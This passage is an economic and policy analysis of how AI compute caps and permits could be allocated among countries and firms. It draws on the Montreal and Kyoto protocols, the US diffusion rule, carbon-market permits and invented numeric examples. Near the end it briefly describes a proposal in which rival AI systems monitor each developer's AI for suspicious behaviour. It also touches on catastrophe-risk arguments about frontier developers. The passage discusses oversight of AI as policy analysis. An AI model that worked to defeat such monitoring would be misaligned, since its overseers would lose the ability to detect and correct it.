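Agreeing on the size of each country's cap could be the hardest part of such a deal. Negotiators often settle on a solution that everyone recognises as the natural one, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Neither of the two simplest formulas for capping robots qualifies. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in the number of robots, and the United States would object to caps that matched the number each country already had.

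For compute, the interests are reversed. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would gain from equal quotas per person, while the United States would gain from quotas based on existing stock. If the cap were the world's 20.2 million advanced chips, equal quotas per person would entitle the United States to fewer than 1 million, although it controls about 15 million. It would have to buy quota for the rest from countries such as India, at a cost that would make ratification very unlikely.

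In principle, the two countries could base quotas for both robots and compute on existing stock, and each would keep its lead in one of them. But China may not consider the two leads equally valuable. A fixed historical share of compute would put China permanently in second place, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it there.

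### The American ceilings of January 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department set compute ceilings for other countries through its "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies were in Tier 1 and could buy advanced American chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in Tier 3 and could buy almost none. All other countries were in Tier 2 and faced national ceilings.

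Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the ceiling as 790 million units of total processing performance per country over 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The rule set the same ceiling for every Tier 2 country, regardless of population or existing stock, so Switzerland, with 9 million people, could import as much as India, with 1.4 billion.

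The exceptions mattered more than the ceiling:

- A country that aligned its own export controls with the American ones could get up to twice as much.
- Less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count, and neither did orders of up to about 1,700 H100s.
- Cloud companies from the United States and Tier 1 countries could build data centres outside the ceiling if the US government had vetted them. They could place no more than 7% of their total compute in any one Tier 2 country.
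- Vetted companies from Tier 2 countries could apply for larger limits of their own.

A Tier 2 country could thus host far more compute than its ceiling allowed if a trusted foreign company ran it. Rhodium Group noted that a Tier 2 country could not get into Tier 1 however well it behaved.

The rule was still far from an international cap. The United States set the ceilings alone and placed none on itself. Countries could not trade unused amounts, and nothing limited the world total.

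The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. One reason it gave was that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Individual licences and bilateral deals replaced general ceilings. In November 2025 the department approved exports to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, which is much more compute than 35,000 H100s.

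In January 2026 the department also began to consider licences for H200 exports to China, on condition that a product's sales there stayed below half of its sales in the United States. This is also a kind of quota, but it rises with the incumbent's purchases rather than depending on the newcomer's past activity. Bilateral deals can fit a country's circumstances better than a common ceiling, but they leave a newcomer unable to predict what it will be allowed to buy after the next policy change.

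### Latecomers in the Montreal and Kyoto treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to cut their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, from 1986 levels, and had ended almost all of it by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had ten years longer. Their baseline was their average use in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. They had to stop increasing their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. A fund financed by industrial countries helped them pay for the change.

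A later baseline lets a poor country grow before its limit applies, but it also rewards growth during the baseline years. The 0.3-kilogram maximum limited that reward for CFCs. In 2016, governments used later baselines again for HFCs, the refrigerants discussed in the previous section. They chose 2020–2022 for most developing countries and 2024–2026 for a smaller group that included India.

Everyone knew in advance that 2020–2022 would be the baseline years for China's HFCs. Chinese refrigerant makers sold HFCs at or below cost in those years as they competed for shares of the future national quota, which their government based on output in the same period. It is hard to say how much this added to China's baseline, because demand for air conditioning was growing anyway.

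An inflated baseline did limited harm for CFCs because every country's allowance eventually fell to zero. A compute cap might stay in place indefinitely, or rise by the same percentage each year for everyone. A state that doubled its stock during the baseline years would then keep the benefit for as long as the agreement lasted.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how an old baseline can set a country's limit far above its current emissions. The protocol limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012, in most cases relative to their 1990 levels. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut their emissions by more than a third. Some other former communist countries could choose an even earlier baseline. Poland chose 1988, and Hungary used its average for 1985–1987.

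By the end of 2012, countries had more than 10 billion tonnes of unused national allowances, most of them Russian or Ukrainian. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a buyer could emit more without the seller making any new cuts. In 2012 governments agreed that, for the next period, they would cancel any part of a country's limit above its average emissions in 2008–2010. The European Union, Japan and several other likely buyers also said they would not buy the old surplus.

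After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had little reason to join with less generous limits. Surplus quotas may similarly be worth granting to a state that would otherwise stay out of a compute agreement and could build large data centres outside it. But the 2012 change shows that states may not be able to rely on a surplus lasting, even when a treaty originally granted it.

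### Four ways to treat one newcomer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agreement caps the world's AI chips at 10 million, all of the same type. When it begins in 2030, state A owns 7 million, state B owns 2.5 million and state C owns 0.5 million. C wants to use 1.5 million by 2035. States can trade quotas, and the right to run one chip for a year costs $5,000.

*Historical share.* Each state receives a quota equal to its stock in 2030. C has to buy the right to run another million chips.

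The agreement cuts every quota by 8% and puts the resulting 0.8 million chips of quota in a reserve for states that started with fewer than 1 million chips. State C claims the whole reserve as it builds new data centres.

Under a *later baseline*, A and B have limits based on 2030, while C may grow freely until 2035 and then receives a baseline equal to its stock. The three baselines add up to more than the cap of 10 million chips, so the agreement reduces them all by the same percentage to fit. The table shows the results if C grows as planned and if it rushes to 2 million chips.

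*Shared compute.* The agreement again cuts every quota by 8%, but the 0.8 million chips go into a jointly run data centre for small states, where C can use them.

| Treatment | A's quota (millions) | B's quota (millions) | C's own quota (millions) | Shared chips C can use (millions) | C's yearly cost of quota for 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical share | 7.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $5.0 billion |
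| Reserve | 6.44 | 2.30 | 1.26 | 0 | $1.2 billion |
| Later baseline, C grows to 1.5 million | 6.36 | 2.27 | 1.36 | 0 | $0.7 billion |
| Later baseline, C rushes to 2 million | 6.09 | 2.17 | 1.74 | 0 | Earns $1.2 billion from its surplus |
| Shared compute | 6.44 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.80 | $1.2 billion |

Historical share is the simplest treatment and gives nobody a reason to build chips they don't need. In a well-functioning market, C can still get all the compute it wants, but it pays $5 billion a year for something A and B received free, and it has to trust its rivals to keep selling. States hold back supplies for strategic reasons more readily than power companies do. The allowance hoarding that Hahn and others analysed is also much more likely with only two large sellers than it was in the European carbon market.

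A reserve reduces C's bill to $1.2 billion. Like the European awards, it subsidises construction, because C receives the free quota only if it builds new data centres. The reserve would be empty by 2036, so a fourth state arriving then would receive no free quota unless the agreement had refilled the reserve or given out only part of it each year.

The later baseline is the most generous to C and the easiest to exploit. When C rushes to 2 million chips, each extra chip adds about three-quarters of a chip to its lasting quota, worth roughly $3,750 a year. A $30,000 chip would pay for itself in eight years even if C never switched it on. Most of the gain would come from A and B. A maximum baseline, like Montreal's 0.3 kilograms, would prevent this. If C's baseline could not exceed 1.5 million chips, the last half-million would add nothing to its quota.

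A temporary excess of chips may matter more than how the quotas are distributed. In 2035, before the reduction, the world has 11 million chips, or 11.5 million if C rushes. Montreal's negotiators could accept extra emissions of refrigerants for a few years because the ozone layer would recover later. But if the compute cap is meant to prevent someone from training a dangerous model, a temporary excess could defeat that purpose. The agreement would then need to make room for C from the start by lowering the limits for A and B in advance.

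A three-year window can also cover years that are unusual for a state. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) modelled what makes a country attractive for data centres and found that speed of construction mattered most. In its ranking, India would rise from fifth place to second if it could build a year faster, and a war that delayed projects by a year and a half would push the United Arab Emirates down to fourth. The Kyoto Protocol dealt with unusual years by letting some countries choose their own base year, but this mostly helped them choose one with higher emissions.

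Shared compute gives C the same number of chips as the reserve does. C doesn't have to build anything to use them, so there is no subsidy for unnecessary data centres. A fourth state that joined later could also have a share, and it and C could then use 0.4 million chips each. Concentrating the chips at one site also makes inspection easier. The drawback for C is that it owns only 0.46 million chips, and whoever runs the joint centre can cut off the rest in a dispute.

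Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* argues that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the European countries already risk much more than technological dependence. They might accept shared compute more readily if they ran the joint centre themselves. The *Blueprint* proposes such a partnership and argues that its members could together produce frontier models. Very small states may prefer shared access anyway, because a quota of a few thousand chips is of little use to a country without the engineers and electricity to run them.

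A gradually released reserve, combined with shared access for states that cannot build, looks the most workable of the four options for a cap that has to hold from the first day. A later baseline with a maximum would suit an agreement whose main problem was persuading fast-growing states to sign.

### When a state retires data centres

Suppose that in 2034 state B shuts down data centres with 1 million chips because they no longer earn enough to cover their electricity bills. Under the historical-share treatment, B holds quota for 2.5 million chips and now uses 1.5 million. If B keeps its quota, it can sell the unused part to C for $5 billion a year. That part is exactly the amount C needs, and the world total stays within the cap.

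If B would lose its quota by shutting down, it has a strong reason to stay open. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a million chips all year takes about $700 million of electricity. B would pay that to protect quota worth $5 billion, and less if the agreement let it leave the chips idle. The European closure rule creates the same incentive, but staying open is much cheaper for B than for a plant under that rule.

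Forfeiture works even worse for chips than for power stations because owners might replace chips after only five years or so. If each retirement cost a state its quota, A and B would lose most of theirs within a decade just by modernising. The agreement would need at least a transfer rule that let new chips take over the quota of old ones. It would also have to decide whether to count chips or computing power, since a newer chip can do much more computation.

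There is also a safety reason to let B keep its quota when it retires chips. Inspectors need to know where old chips go, because a state could move them to a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can usually spot undisguised facilities with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If reporting a retirement reduced B's quota, B would have a reason not to report it. Letting B keep the quota only after inspectors have watched it destroy the chips would encourage prompt reporting.

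The argument for taking away B's quota is the same one critics made against Kyoto's surplus. B might have abandoned the data centres without any agreement, and selling its quota lets C expand when total compute would otherwise have fallen. If 10 million chips are safe, it doesn't matter whether B or C runs a million of them. If they aren't, the remedy is to lower the cap for everyone, since taking away B's quota would mostly persuade B to keep its old chips.

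Letting B keep the quota forever would be harder to defend, because B could leave the AI industry and still collect money from newcomers for decades. As with free allowances, an expiry date for all quotas would limit this, provided that the next allocation didn't depend on recent stocks of chips. Governments might find it hard to keep a promise to ignore those stocks, as the changes to Kyoto's second period suggest.

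An agreement that lets a state keep unused quota also needs a rule on whether the state can save it for later years. Under a limit on the number of chips, saving has little meaning, because computing time that B did not use last year is gone. Under a yearly limit on operations, B could save several years' quota and use it all on one very large training run. Carbon markets allow saving because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whenever it is emitted. The danger from a training run may depend on its size, so a compute agreement that counted operations would need to ban saving or set a separate limit on the size of each run.

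## Newcomer AI developers: permits for firms that start late or stop

A government with a compute quota must decide which companies may use it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would give companies free allowances for running AI models. But under Plan A, as Buteau summarizes it, governments would auction permits, so every company would pay.

### Free allowances by formula

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme covers inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. It leaves out training, because they think a cap there would harm research. Each company above a threshold number of operations would receive every year

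allowances = O × B × C

where O is the number of operations it runs for customers, B a benchmark for the power one operation needs, and C an "assistance factor", normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them.

A company that uses exactly the benchmark amount of power per operation gets all the allowances it needs for free. One that uses 20% less can sell a fifth of its allowances.

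Bornstein and Bedi give no rule for companies that start or stop, so the treatment of these companies depends on how the regulator measures O. They describe O as current output, but also point to the EU's two-year average as a model. In the invented example below, four companies each run 100,000 identical chips for customers in 2032, all at the benchmark. The right to run one chip for a year costs $5,000, as in the example of the three states.

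| Company | Chips in 2030 and 2031 | Formula with current use | Formula with average of previous two years | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100,000 and 100,000 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays $500 million |
| New in 2032 | None | Pays nothing | Pays $500 million | Pays $500 million |
| Doubling every year | 25,000 and 50,000 | Pays nothing | Pays $313 million | Pays $500 million |
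| Shrinking | 200,000 and 150,000 | Pays nothing | Earns $375 million | Pays $500 million |

Under the two-year average, the newcomer pays as much as it would at an auction, while its steady rival pays nothing. This matters more for AI than for cement because few cement plants double their output every year. The EU avoids the problem for new factories by basing their permits on their actual output in the early years, and an AI regulator could do the same.

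A company below the threshold needs no allowances, which protects the smallest newcomers, but it also receives none. Bornstein and Bedi hope that start-ups and academics will earn money by selling surplus allowances, though only those large enough to be in the scheme would have any to sell.

The formula also measures output oddly, because Bornstein and Bedi's O counts operations, which are more like an input. A steelworks in the EU ETS earns allowances for tonnes of steel, not for the coal it burns. Under the formula, a company that redesigns its model to answer the same questions with half the operations loses half its allowances, yet Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for exactly this kind of saving. Counting answers instead would fix the incentive, but a one-line answer and a day of programming work are hard to measure in the same unit.

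The regulator would also have to separate inference from research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their illustrative disclosure, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for research that makes AI more capable. A cap on inference would not cover most of that company's compute, and the company would have a reason to relabel some of its inference as research.

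### Why the formula may not reduce computing

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their scheme use fewer operations than they would without it. In their model, a company running x operations suffers a loss of 1/x^k from imperfect answers and pays a for each operation. Without the scheme, it does best at

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances for one operation cost b, the best choice falls to

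x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The proof treats the company's allocation as a fixed number. But the formula ties the allocation to the operations the company runs. If each operation earns back a share m of the allowances it uses, its net cost is a + b(1 − m), and the best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b(1 − m)))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company runs 10 units of computing without the scheme and 7.1 with a fixed allocation. If the formula is based on current use, a company at the benchmark earns back everything (m = 1) and runs 10 units again. A company efficient enough to earn back 125% runs 11.5, more than without the scheme. Using a two-year average instead changes little for the company at the benchmark. At a discount rate of 10%, its delayed allowances keep 87% of their value and it runs 9.4 units.

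The company still gains by using less power per operation, but not by running fewer operations, as with ex post adjustment in the EU. The EU's output-based awards fall under a fixed cap, but Bornstein and Bedi's formula sets no total, so if every company doubles its output, the number of allowances doubles too.

### The reasons for giving allowances away

Bornstein and Bedi argue that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, as many allowances as Harvey AI, a much smaller company, because OpenAI would have to turn users away. But OpenAI could keep serving them by buying Harvey's spare allowances, though this would cost it money. Even if equal free shares would be unfair, it doesn't follow that allowances should be free. European power companies also have huge numbers of customers, and most have had to buy their allowances since 2013.

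Their other reason is "AI leakage", the risk that companies would move abroad to avoid paying. This is a better argument, and it does require tying allowances to domestic use. A company given a fixed number of free allowances could move its data centres abroad and sell the allowances. Computing is also easier to relocate than cement production, since sending answers across borders costs almost nothing.

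The worry that companies will move abroad applies mainly to a national scheme. Under an international cap, a company saves nothing on permits by moving to another member state where they cost the same. A national regulator could also require permits for all computing that serves domestic customers, wherever the chips are. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a similar idea for a public investment fund, with companies' contributions based on their domestic sales so that moving abroad would not reduce them. But the regulator would have difficulty checking foreign data centres, a problem that free allocation avoids.

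### Permits for the highest bidder

A regulator can auction permits without knowing how much compute each company used in the past. Newcomers and incumbents pay the same price, and a shrinking company buys fewer permits. If permits last several years, the company can sell those it no longer needs.

Plan A favors incumbents more than this suggests. Buteau describes it as limiting how fast companies deploy new compute. If chips already in place need no permits, their owners have in effect received free permits. With total compute doubling every year, that advantage would fade quickly, because the original chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years.

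A newcomer would also need permission to buy chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that factories would deliver only to licensed customers and "existing companies" such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training the models. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies to catch up, so other companies would presumably get licences too. Whoever grants the licences would still have more power over entry than the auctioneer.

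Another rule in the plan accidentally favours incumbents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the data centres built after it should be destroyed, to return everyone to their earlier position. A company founded after the deal would lose every data centre it had built, while incumbents would keep whatever remained of their old ones. Lenders would consider this risk when deciding whether to lend to a newcomer.

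As with carbon allowances, the dangers for newcomers are that a dominant firm will hoard permits and that credit will be costly for them. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. Wealth alone is no reason to outbid newcomers by overpaying for permits, since a rich company loses as much on a bad purchase as a poor one.

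Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) cites radio spectrum as a resource that governments used to allocate and began to auction in the 1990s. Britain had four established operators when it auctioned five mobile phone licences in 2000, and it reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. Compute regulators could reserve permits in the same way, or limit how many one bidder may buy. The newcomer would still pay for its permits, so the reserve would not subsidise unneeded data centres.

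The auction's other advantage is that it raises revenue. Plan A's citizens' dividend would start at $25,000 per person in 2033. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. If they are right, free permits would give companies a share of the only asset that still earns much income.

### An ageing cluster

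This example is invented. A company owns a cluster of 100,000 old chips and rents them out. Electricity and maintenance cost $1,000 a year for each chip. The permit to run one costs $5,000 a year and covers one kilowatt, which is what the chip uses. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the rent on the old ones falls:

| | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
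| Yearly rent per chip | $7,000 | $5,500 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $900 |

The owner runs the chips as long as the rent covers running costs and the permit's effective cost. For simplicity, the rent is the same under every rule.

| Rule | Rent needed to keep running | Owner switches off at the start of |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1,000 | 2037 |
| Owner buys permits, or keeps free ones after switching off | $6,000 | 2033 |
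| Owner forfeits free permits by switching off | $1,000 | 2037 |
| Bornstein and Bedi's formula, with a benchmark of half the old chips' power use | $3,500 | 2035 |

Because the owner would forfeit its permits by shutting the cluster down, it keeps the cluster running for four extra years. Over that time each chip earns $9,500 after running costs, while its permits could have sold for $20,000. The difference for the whole cluster is $1.05 billion. A newcomer that would have used those permits for better chips has to buy permits elsewhere or wait.

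The benchmark works better than plain forfeiture because the owner has to buy half the permits, but it still keeps old chips running two years too long.

A transfer rule would let the owner move the permits to new chips. If the owner would otherwise have to buy permits for new chips, it again switches the cluster off in 2033. But if every new chip qualifies for a free permit, the owner gains nothing by moving an old one and keeps the cluster running until 2037. The second case is Ellerman's result on transfers with the difference between the two allocations set to zero.

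If the owner could instead keep all the permits as long as a tenth of the chips were running, it would switch off 90,000 chips from 2033 and sell their permits for $450 million a year. Newcomers would get most of the permits, but they would be paying a company that kept its remaining chips running to qualify for them.

Owners may soon be able to plan such decisions better. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the American exchange CME planned to list futures (contracts that fix a price in advance) on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. A regulator could also use a public price for an older chip to estimate when its owner ought to retire it.

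### How long the delay should be

The ten-year rule weakened the reward for running a plant by delaying that reward. For compute permits, the delay has to suit the discount rate and the expected permit price, not the equipment's lifetime. Chips last perhaps five years and a power station 40, so scaling the ten-year delay to a chip's lifetime would cut it to 15 months. At a discount rate of 10%, an allowance due in 15 months keeps 89% of its value, so the delay would do little to weaken the reward.

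The table gives the delay that reduces a permit's present value to 39% of its value without the delay. At a 10% discount rate with a constant price, that delay is ten years.

| Expected permit price | 10% discount rate | 25% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 years | 4.3 years |
| Falls 20% a year | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Halves every year | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |

A start-up might well discount at 25%, while a large cloud company with cheap credit might use 10%. If the cap grew as fast as Plan A's, permit prices could fall quickly, and a delay of two or three years might be long enough. Under a fixed cap, permit prices could hold steady, and the delay would have to be much longer.

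A long delay also causes problems in a growing industry. If total computing doubles every year, a four-year-old record covers only a sixteenth of today's use. The regulator could scale up everyone's allocation, but that would divide the whole quota among companies that existed four years ago, leaving newcomers entirely dependent on a separate award.

For compute, a schedule for phasing out free permits seems better than a delay. A government could allocate free permits once, based on past compute use, and replace a quarter of the original amount with auctioned permits each year until none were left. Firms could not get more free permits by running more chips, and newcomers would compete with incumbents that hold free permits for four years at most.

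### Mergers, bankruptcies, leases and shell companies

European allowances belonged to an installation, so it hardly mattered who owned the installation. An AI developer is harder to tie to a particular site, because it may own no data centre and can move its models between other companies' chips.

If permits are allocated according to use, a merger changes little, because the merged company's use is the sum of its parts. With a reserve for newcomers, however, a large developer could buy a start-up for its permits. The government could take back reserved permits after a takeover, but this would lower the price investors can expect for a start-up, making start-ups harder to finance. The government would also need to define control, since Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, without owning either outright.

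When chips are leased, the regulator has to decide who holds the permit. Suppose a cloud company leases 300,000 chips to a new developer. If free permits go to the chips' owner, the cloud company builds up the record and the developer has none when it wants its own data centre. European importers of filled air conditioners were in the same position as the developer under the HFC quotas. If free permits go to the user, the regulator has to track leases that may last only hours. An auction avoids the problem because the data centre's operator can buy the permits and pass on the cost in the rent, and inspectors can check the permits against the chips on site.

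When a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell its permits. American regulators faced this problem after a 1996 spectrum auction for smaller companies, which let winners pay in instalments. One winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt in 1998. The regulator tried to take the licences back, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not cancel them merely because NextWave had failed to pay. The dispute kept the spectrum largely out of use for years.

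Yearly permits with payment in advance would limit such disputes, but newcomers would need more cash. A closed power station emits nothing, but a bankrupt AI developer leaves behind trained models that a buyer can copy and run. The regulator would therefore need to approve the buyer, even if the permits had expired.

Shell companies are easier to stop than they were under the HFC system if developers must have real chips at an inspected site to claim newcomer status. It is harder to stop a developer from splitting into smaller companies to escape the scheme. If Bornstein and Bedi's threshold were 10^25 operations a year, a developer that ran 4 × 10^25 could escape by dividing itself into five companies. The HFC system's rule on common owners would prevent the simplest splits, and any limit on what one bidder can buy would need the same rule.

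### Should there be more frontier developers?

All these rules assume that newcomers are welcome. Few people would object to newcomers that only run existing models, but opinions differ on newcomers that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, because a few chief executives or one president could control vast numbers of brilliant AI workers. He wants other companies and countries to catch up. Bornstein and Bedi share the worry and ask who could restrain a company that had developed human-level general AI. Growiec and colleagues doubt that the market alone will produce many rivals, because training is so expensive and software spreads so easily to new hardware that the industry tends towards natural monopoly. That suggests permits alone would not open the industry to newcomers.

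On the other side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping everyone from building AI far beyond human ability until they can do so safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute give the reason in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If one failure anywhere is fatal, each additional developer adds to the risk. They want to stop incumbents too, so their argument doesn't support protecting the companies already at the frontier.

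Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is then 4.9% with five developers and 18% with 20. Competition could raise the risk further by leading each developer to spend less on safety.

The calculation assumes that a newcomer is as dangerous as an incumbent and doesn't affect the other developers. Under a cap, though, a newcomer's compute comes from other developers, so the largest ones can train less. Newcomers can also help to monitor their rivals. In *Introducing Plan A*, AI systems from other companies and countries watch each developer's AI for suspicious behaviour, which would be impossible with only one developer. The plan's ceiling on capabilities and its public research are meant to remove the reason to race. If the deal broke down, however, dozens of companies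 would be close to the frontier instead of a few.

The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether inspection and a common ceiling would work. People who trust these measures can welcome newcomers, but those who don't will want as few developers as possible, preferably none. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this choice would arise, because a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the companies.

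Carbon trading never had this dispute because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a century-old utility or a start-up. Regulators could therefore let allowances go to the highest bidder, whoever that was. The harm from compute, however, may depend on who uses it, how carefully, and how much they use at once. One company with 10 million chips can train a model that ten separate companies with a million each cannot, but dividing the chips among ten companies also means ten sets of employees and ten security systems that may fail.

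A permit market would therefore need a separate check on buyers, at least for training. A government could let any company buy permits to serve customers with approved models, but license frontier training more strictly. Newcomers could then enter the business easily, but they would rely on incumbents for models unless the licensed developers had to share theirs.
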